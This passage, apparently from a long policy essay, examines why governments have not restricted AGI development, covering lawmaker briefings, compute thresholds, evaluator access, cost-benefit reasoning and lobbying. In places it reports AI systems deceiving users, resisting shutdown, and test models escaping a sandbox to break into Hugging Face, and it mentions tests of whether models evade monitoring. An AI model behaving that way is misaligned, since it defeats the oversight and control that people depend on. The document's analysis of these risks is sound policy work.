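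If lawmakers have never considered AGI, telling them about it should make a difference. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to ban superintelligence, has tried this in the UK. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. She met members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, or sometimes only their staff.

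Many of the people she met had not known about the issue. They were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. ControlAI asked them to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Early on, staff and MPs told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

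This doesn't mean that over 70% of briefings succeeded, because some supporters joined through colleagues. The 140 also exclude lawmakers who refused a meeting. García Martínez is describing her own campaign and had no comparison group. The supporters are a small minority of the more than 1,500 members of these legislatures. In December 2025 ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

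The first ten supporters were the hardest to sign up, and recruitment became easier after about 40 or 50, when supporters began to introduce their colleagues. García Martínez acknowledges that the evidence about AI was also changing over this period. But if some lawmakers were waiting for others to sign, part of what looked like disbelief was reluctance to be the first to say something strange. Public statements, including the ones in the congressional review, would then be a poor guide to what politicians privately think.

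One parliamentarian, who had accepted the problem but had no obvious next step, interrupted a briefing to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that ControlAI drafted, but it is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The British government has still not brought forward the binding rules it promised in 2024.

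### Trump's "hoax"

President Trump made the most prominent statement of disbelief on 14 September 2026, when he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told him the robots would not take over.

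Trump's statements reflect the view that AI is powerful but safe in the right hands, rather than doubt about the technology. In the same series of posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, ABC News reports, so he evidently thought AI could do some harm. In November he called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said that Americans had "just invented" superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. He wants more AI, which is consistent with that view.

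His tone changed within two months. In early November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the risks could be managed and that "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not put the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management.

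In the same speech he rejected strong rules, though news outlets report his words differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation". The second version might leave room for strong American rules, but in both versions he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" AI.

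Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to saying it needed careful management, and he opposed strong regulation both times. In between, he signed only the voluntary White House Accord. If disbelief had been his main reason for refusing binding limits, we would expect his policy to have moved further when he softened his view. But two months may be too short for his policy to change, or he may still think the worst outcomes are imaginary. He may also never have held the "hoax" view firmly. A politician who opposes regulation for other reasons risks little by calling the danger a hoax, so officials' statements of disbelief can also be insincere.

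### How much disbelief explains

In 2021 disbelief and unfamiliarity were probably enough by themselves to prevent restriction, because a legislature in which almost nobody has considered AGI will not require a license to build it, whatever lobbyists or foreign rivals do. Direct evidence from that time is thin, but in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, García Martínez was still meeting parliamentarians who didn't know about the issue. They are unlikely to have known more before ChatGPT.

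In 2026, disbelief and silence probably still matter a lot in Congress, because a licensing law needs majorities in both chambers and only about 20 members had publicly taken AGI seriously at the start of the year. They matter less in the executive branch, where a substantial number of security officials expect AGI soon. If every member of Congress shared the views of the specialists whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed, a law that let the government block dangerous models would be much more likely. A cap or a ban might still fail, since those specialists were almost evenly split between favoring speed and favoring safety.

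Disbelief helps explain which dangers governments have acted on. After Mythos, the White House ordered tests for hacking ability, a danger officials had seen firsthand. It has required nothing comparable for loss of control, which the president had called a hoax. Officials would act this way if they believed only in dangers they had seen, but also if they took every warning seriously and only knew how to test for hacking.

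## Not knowing what to restrict, or when

An official can believe that an AGI programme is dangerous and still not know how a law should define the activity she wants to stop, how to tell whether a company is doing it, or when to act. If this is why governments have not imposed restrictions, we would expect officials to be willing to fund better information, prefer powers that work without a definition of AGI, and support a workable bill once somebody drafts one.

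### Two rules and some hard cases

A simple rule could target a company's goals or its actions. A purpose rule would ban companies from developing AI with the aim of building AGI or superintelligence. A compute rule would require a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold California already uses for its disclosure requirements.

| Hard case | Purpose rule | Compute rule |
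| --- | --- | --- |
| A company drops the word "AGI" and keeps training larger models | Allows it, unless a court infers the aim | Requires a licence above the threshold |
| A student writes a thesis on how to build AGI, using a few chips | Would forbid it if it covered individuals | Allows it |
| A laboratory trains an enormous model that only forecasts the weather | Allows it | Requires a licence |
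| A company learns to train a stronger model with a tenth of the computing power | Depends on what the company says it wants | Allows it below the threshold |

A company could comply with the purpose rule by describing its aims differently, without changing anything its engineers do. Musk and Amodei already use other words for their aims, for their own reasons. Courts usually infer intentions from conduct that is hard to explain innocently, but training a bigger language model has an obvious innocent explanation, which is that customers will pay to use it.

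The compute rule avoids arguments about motive, and officials can apply it before a model exists because a company has to plan a large training run in advance. But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. These included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Under a 10^26 rule, Anthropic would not have needed permission to train them.

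IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because they relied on this threshold alone. He also said that since June Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although he expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more than 10^26.

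A lower threshold would help for a while. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would make up for about two years of progress at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Legislators could let an agency update the number, but each cut would make the rule cover more developers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected that a lower threshold could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Limiting the rule to large developers, as McCandlish suggests, would address much of that objection.

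Other measures fail in different ways. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. According to his figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

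Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of the finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring. This combination is closer to what legislators care about, but nobody can run those tests until the model has been trained. A regulator therefore has to use a crude measure before training, a better one afterward, or both.

### Facts that only the companies have

Anthropic disclosed figures showing that the 10^26 threshold was missing frontier models, which is how outsiders found out. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic also revealed three unreleased models in the same disclosure, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

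The US government's main evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that CAISI has no mandate to make companies report AI incidents or to enforce anything. In 2025 the Trump administration redirected it towards standards and innovation, and its evaluations now concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks, not on loss of control.

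The British government gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's forerunner in 2024. Despite its larger initial funding, the British institute didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House objected.

Evaluators who do get a model may not see much of it. Mehta notes that government institutes often have less access than a company's own testers, and proposes a score that weights each hour of testing by how much the tester could see. An hour with the model's internals counts in full and an hour through the ordinary customer interface counts as 0.2, so 1,000 hours of government testing through that interface would equal 200 hours with full access. The weights are placeholders, but a government should not treat the two kinds of testing as equal.

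In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The AI commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump at Mythos, the rate of progress had not changed. A regulator without inside access could easily have missed the acceleration.

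Even METR's report had gaps, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the material, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator in confidence. Companies already send California confidential summaries of their internal risks.

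David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments would struggle to match the companies' expertise because the companies pay so much more, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. National security specialists in the United States have made similar complaints about dependence on industry. Krueger thought the companies' secrecy was easier to fix than the government's shortage of talent. He said that companies published most of their research about five years earlier but now release very little, and that no law requires independent oversight. On his account, governments are ignorant partly because they have not regulated, so ignorance can't fully explain why they haven't.

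### Who brings evidence to regulators

If regulators depended on industry for all their evidence, we might expect companies to supply most of the research that regulators read. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, after excluding very short comments and mass mailings. They used language models to help find and classify the sources each comment cited.

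Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research papers. Tran and colleagues found little support for the theory that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. Much of the cited research was new, however, with 42% of citations to research papers going to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

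A citation count misses the knowledge that matters most here, such as how a company's unreleased model behaved last week, because the company has nothing to cite and outsiders don't know about it. The study also doesn't measure whether agencies relied on the sources, and companies can influence officials through lobbying and testimony. So the study shows that regulators have plenty of outside evidence about AI in general, but not that they have enough to judge a particular training run.

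### Acting early or waiting

Even with good information, an official has to decide when to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government could control it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built their businesses and habits around it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

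Collingridge thought governments should favor decisions they could later reverse over trying to predict every harm, according to an essay on AI governance in Just Security, an online law journal. The essay objects that reversal may come too late to prevent harm.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed they should. He imagines a treaty under which states ban training above a compute threshold and gather large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. He lists 15 ways this could become harder or impossible.

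He rates five of them "almost impossible" to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient ways to build or run AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can operate by itself. He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Training makes many copies of the model, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train models.

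Barnett considers six other losses difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. He thinks governments could reverse the remaining four: unreliable monitoring of chips, the companies' political influence, states' refusal to allow inspections and a lack of enforcement. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and his institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. But his reasoning about copies is hard to dispute, because a model is a file that can be copied like any other.

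Anthropic's disclosure makes his treaty harder but not yet unworkable. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 chips more than nine months, and inspectors could look for a cluster of that size. After one year of progress at the fastest rate Barnett cites, the same chips could reach the same capability in about five days.

People often treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. Whether it is a good reason depends partly on how likely the government is to be able to stop a disaster later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted development has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that does 100 units of harm, and that restricting it now would prevent the disaster but do 4 units of harm. Suppose also that waiting would reveal whether the danger is real, and ignore any harm from restricting later. If the government would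 still have a 90% chance of being able to stop the disaster, the expected harm from waiting is 10% × 10% × 100, or 1 unit, so it should wait. If that chance were only 30%, the expected harm would be 7 units, so it should restrict now, even though the evidence about the danger is the same.

A government could also wait to restrict but track chips and require reports in the meantime. If these measures cost 0.5 and raised the chance of successful later control from 30% to 80%, the total expected cost would be 2.5, lower than for restricting immediately or simply waiting. Barnett recommends measures of this kind, along with keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and opening talks with China. He also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so a government that waits for a clear signal may not get one in time.

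The same logic can favour waiting if the restriction itself is hard to undo, for example because a country permanently loses its lead or an agency never gives up its powers. But this is mainly an argument against bans and strict licensing. It gives an uncertain official little reason to oppose gathering better information about chips and unreleased models, which would help her whichever way she later decided.

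### Powers that need no definition of AGI

Governments already regulate things they understand poorly. International rules require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and Mehta notes that regulators have found the measures of risk useful even though they are estimates. Drug regulators can approve a medicine without knowing exactly how it works, because they can make the manufacturer show that it is safe enough. But while a company can try a new drug on a few hundred patients and count the side effects, nobody has an equally good test for whether a future AI system will escape human control. This makes it harder to decide when to grant a licence, but doesn't prevent a government from requiring one.

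The US government has also stopped AI models without defining AGI. Its export controls of June 2026 applied to two specific Anthropic models. Representative Ted Lieu said afterwards that the Commerce Department had been forced to use an export law in an awkward way, and he backed a bill that would let the government shut models down, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

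Other drafts rely on the size of the company or the scale of the harm. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, includes an emergency shutdown power and reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. That threshold is very high, as critics of the draft said, but the definition is usable. None of these bills had become law by December 2026, but a lack of legal language was not the obstacle.

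Definitions matter more for the narrower question of who controls the building of AGI, because a rule about training has to apply before the model has done anything, whereas a government can often identify a dangerous product by what it has done. Even so, legislators could require every developer above a certain level of spending to give notice of large training runs, and let officials delay them. OpenAI has asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That disclosure and safety duty would not let officials stop the training, but it shows that a law can cover the period before release without defining AGI.

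The American government's decision to stop requiring reports from AI developers is further evidence against this explanation. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Mehta argues that the gap in official powers has widened since then. The threshold would have missed many of the 2026 Claude models, but officials whose main problem was ignorance would have lowered it or asked for different facts rather than giving up the reports and later settling for voluntary reviews.

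Uncertainty about what to restrict, and when, probably explained more of the lack of restrictions in 2023 and 2024 than it does now. It was then Anthropic's own reason for proposing nothing stricter than disclosure requirements. It still helps explain why governments prefer having powers over particular releases to limiting training. It explains much less well why so few governments have demanded the right to see what the companies are training, unless officials think even this would cost too much.

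## The judgement that restriction would do more harm than good

An official may know how to write a workable rule for AGI companies and still decide against it because she thinks it would do more harm than good. On this view, the lack of restrictions is a decision, and perhaps a correct one. The case for it has four premises:

1. Continued development adds little risk, or nobody has shown that it adds much.
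2. Restriction would give up large benefits.
3. Existing law on liability, consumer protection and security covers the harms AI really causes.
4. A state strong enough to stop AI development would itself be dangerous.

Someone can oppose restriction without accepting all four reasons. A person who is sure the danger is negligible hardly needs another reason, and one who fears governments more than AI might oppose restriction even if AGI is dangerous.

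### How much risk continued development adds

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but to spread slowly through the economy, with people staying in control.

They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By speculative, they mean that the risk might turn out to be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with more measurements. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle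 whether a war will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a company tries an AI system on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they consider this an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals.

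But this kind of filtering works only on systems that somebody is deciding whether to adopt. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still in testing and had escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. An AGI programme's most capable systems would also start out inside the company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November that developers might have AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year, and that their risk assessments probably wouldn't catch a loss of control in time. He put the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

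Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, was unmoved by the break-in. In Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compared it to an alien landing. Narayanan (2026) was more careful. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the "normal technology" view holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it.

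This position is reasonable, but its low estimate of risk depends on efforts like OpenAI's automated AI researcher failing, or at least progressing slowly. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and forecasters who expect much faster change agree that AI will behave mostly like a normal tool before strong AGI. The two camps therefore disagree most about what happens afterwards, which is the period that matters for restricting AGI programmes.

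Some sceptics doubt that there will be such a period. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence, and that any system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will eventually surpass humans. Pinker's point about experiments is a good reason to expect some delays, but it doesn't show that AI will stop at the human level.

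*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that they were also divided. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone who holds both views might well fund safety research but oppose a ban. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026.

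### The benefits at stake

In the Townhall column *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argues that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all. If so, it would also prevent the medicines and scientific discoveries that better models would have produced.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks most of those benefits don't require AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans, but to keep building what he calls Tool AI, which may be very strong in one or two of them. For example, a system can be superhuman at predicting how proteins fold without being able to run a company.

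He proposes four measures to "close the gates" to AGI:

- Developers would measure and report the computing power they use.
- Governments would put hard caps on computing power, both for training a model and for running it.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.
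- The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone could develop them.

The best reply to Aguirre is that customers often want the combination of generality, autonomy and intelligence he would restrict. A programming agent is useful because it can work on many different problems without supervision, and it becomes more useful as it gets smarter. Aguirre's distinction is clear in extreme cases, but he would have to draw the line among products companies already sell.

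Aguirre also allows that humanity might build more powerful AI later, once it knows how to do so safely. Restriction would then only delay the benefits, but the delay would still be a serious harm. If AGI would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a five-year delay would mean five million more deaths.

### Laws already on the books

Raus says that if an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, the government should enforce existing laws and amend them narrowly where they don't fit. Dickinson (2026) makes the scholarly case for this approach in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that since the printing press, societies have responded to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws often protect established firms and soon become outdated. In his view, legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules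 for it, but courts can apply old principles of injury, contract and crime to new cases as they arise, such as defamation by chatbots and deepfakes.

Liability works well for harms that have a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most 1% of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the company far too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, there would be no court to hear a lawsuit. Aguirre adds that some of the changes he fears, such as replacing workers wholesale or concentrating power in a few companies, could come from legal uses of AI.

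The R Street Institute would rely on private rules as well as the courts. Insurers are starting to cover AI risks, and an insurer that expects to pay for a developer's mistakes can demand better safety or charge more. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so insurance doesn't solve the problem for the largest losses. So the claim that existing law is enough is convincing only if catastrophe is very unlikely.

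### Fear of a state that could stop AI

R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the proposed ban as "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". R Street generally dislikes regulation, but the concern does not depend on that view. To enforce a ban, officials would need to know who has powerful chips and what they are doing with them, and a later government could use that knowledge for other purposes.

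Narayanan and Kapoor developed this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a response to the journalist Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts much of what they say about AI and the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, and bypasses the normal legislative process.

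Opponents of restriction expect it to escalate. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to license more developers, then restrict downloadable models, then perhaps control where researchers may work. They point out that the US government used export controls to limit encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

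Aguirre answers that doing nothing also concentrates power. A few companies could come to control much of the economy through AI, and might then take over governments or be taken over by them. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentration, but they would respond by encouraging competition and open models. That would make a superintelligence harder to contain, if one were possible. They admit this conflict and say that compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work.

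Part of the disagreement is factual. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce caps without watching everyone, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Aguirre seems right about today's largest training runs, but Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that enforcement would become more intrusive as training gets cheaper.

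### The break-even point

Suppose a restriction does harm H and is meant to prevent a loss L. If it lowers the probability of that loss by d, it reduces the expected loss by d × L, so it does more good than harm when d is greater than H/L. This depends on how far the restriction lowers the probability, not on how high the probability was. Someone who puts the probability at 2% could therefore support a rule that would remove most of the danger. A rule that left the probability unchanged would only do harm, so even someone who puts it at 20% should oppose that rule.

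Suppose a restriction costs $1 trillion, an invented figure, and makes a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people less likely. If we value preventing each death at $10 million, which is close to the figures American regulators use, the loss from the catastrophe is $100 trillion. The restriction's benefits then exceed its cost if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. For the surveyed security specialists who put that probability at 10% or more, the restriction would need to remove at most about a tenth of the risk.

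| Assumption changed | The restriction must lower the probability by more than |
| --- | --- |
| None (C is $1 trillion, L is $100 trillion) | 1 percentage point |
| The catastrophe kills 1 million people | 10 points |
| The catastrophe kills all 8 billion people | 0.00125 points, or 1 in 80,000 |
| The loss comes in 20 years, discounted at 1% a year | 1.2 points |
| The loss comes in 20 years, discounted at 5% a year | 2.7 points |
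| The restriction has only a one-in-five chance of working | 5 points if it works |
| The restriction also delays a cure, at a cost of 5 million lives | 51 points |

The discount rate is how much less we count a loss for each year it is delayed. At 5% a year, a loss of $100 trillion in 20 years counts as about $38 trillion now. Discounting matters a good deal for slow problems, but not much here if AGI is close. At the same rate, discounting a loss five years away would raise the threshold only from 1 point to 1.3.

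The size of the loss matters far more. Once extinction is a possibility, even the delayed cure raises the threshold only to about 0.06 points, so nearly any restriction that helps at all seems worthwhile. But Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting who may build powerful AI could make things worse, by leaving everyone dependent on a few models and drawing attention away from other defences. If a restriction has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of disaster by 3 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 5, it raises the probability by 0.2 points on average. It then fails the test however large L is, and its expected harm grows with L.

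Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophe, and personal estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that nobody should trust a threshold of 0.00125 points. But an official has to decide whether or not she does the sum, and by doing it she can at least see what she would need to believe to justify her decision. For extinction, she should worry less about the exact probability than about whether the restriction would reduce the risk or increase it.

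A government can also lower C by how it designs the rule. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its capabilities research and resume training if others don't follow. A law could include a similar condition. If a six-month trial cost $50 billion, the break-even point against the $100 trillion loss would fall to 0.05 percentage points, but a trial that nobody joined would probably not reduce the danger much.

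### Whether governments reasoned this way

This can be a good argument for inaction without being the reason governments have not acted. If Narayanan and Kapoor had persuaded officials, we would expect those officials to have adopted the rest of their programme too. The two researchers want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, through incident reporting, whistleblower protection, research on risks and better defences for hospitals and power grids. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed something similar, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*. It wants the United States to spend money now on understanding frontier AI, verifying possible agreements and planning for emergencies, to keep the country's options open.

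The federal government had done little to build resilience by May 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor called its record underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. The June executive order on cybersecurity is a partial exception.

Fear of state power explains the White House's position even less well. A month after their essay appeared, the administration forced Anthropic's models off the market without a new law from Congress. President Trump opposed limits for a different reason, economic growth. He promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry", as quoted in Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026), but did not weigh that growth against the chance of a disaster.

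A government that had made a careful judgement might have published its reasoning. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, but negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later. It is unclear whether any government has published a comparable assessment of a cap or licence for frontier training. Even if none has, that would be fairly weak evidence against a careful judgement, because officials rarely have to publish calculations for rules they never proposed. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) say in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that legislators have no standard method for comparing AI policies.

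Britain's inaction is hard to explain as a judgement against regulation, since its government had promised binding requirements. The explanation fits California much better. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He objected that it targeted models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed the state's disclosure law. Rejecting a power to restrict while requiring transparency is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They report that the 2024 bill's opponents included scholars who sincerely thought the state was overstepping its authority and companies protecting their own interests. Newsom heard from both, so we can't determine from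 his stated reasons which group mattered more.

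## Organised interests: lobbying, election money and capture

Companies had a financial reason to oppose the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and plenty of money to do so. Who puts pressure on officials may matter more than what those officials believe about AGI. Public choice, which explains political decisions by the incentives of voters, officials and organised groups, predicts that a few companies can often defeat a rule even when the public would gain more from it than the companies would lose.

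### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake often organise more effectively than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a licensing rule would cost five AI companies $10 billion each and be worth $200 to each of 340 million Americans. The companies would lose $50 billion and the public would gain $68 billion, a net gain of $18 billion for the country.

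Suppose one company could lower the rule's chance of passing from 50% to 45% by spending $100 million on lobbying. This would save it $500 million on average, so the spending is worthwhile even if the other four companies do nothing. A citizen who gives up a weekend to campaign for the rule might raise its chance by one in a million, which is worth a fiftieth of a cent to her. If other people got the rule passed, she would receive her $200 without campaigning, which economists call free riding.

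Higher stakes don't solve the problem. If she believes the rule would lower her own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and values her life at $10 million, the rule is worth $100,000 to her. But her weekend of campaigning is still worth only ten cents. People do campaign out of conviction, and one rich donor can pay for a whole campaign. So Olson's argument suggests that a movement to restrict AI will rely heavily on a few large donors.

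### Blocking a rule or profiting from it

Olson's five companies want to block the rule. But the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, because it can protect them from competition. He wrote that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this line to the AI companies. This is the classic theory of regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry, or of some firms in it, and away from the public's. For example, the board that regulated American airlines approved no new major carriers in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

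In 1983 Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission economist, described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors on Sundays. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and established developers would be the bootleggers if a licence kept newer rivals out. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance, as scholars and companies did against SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed.

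We would expect to see no law or a weak one if companies have blocked restrictions, and a licensing agency that suits the largest developers if they have captured AI policy in Stigler's sense. The United States has no such agency, so critics who blame "capture" for the lack of AI law are mostly describing blocking.

### What the lobbying records show

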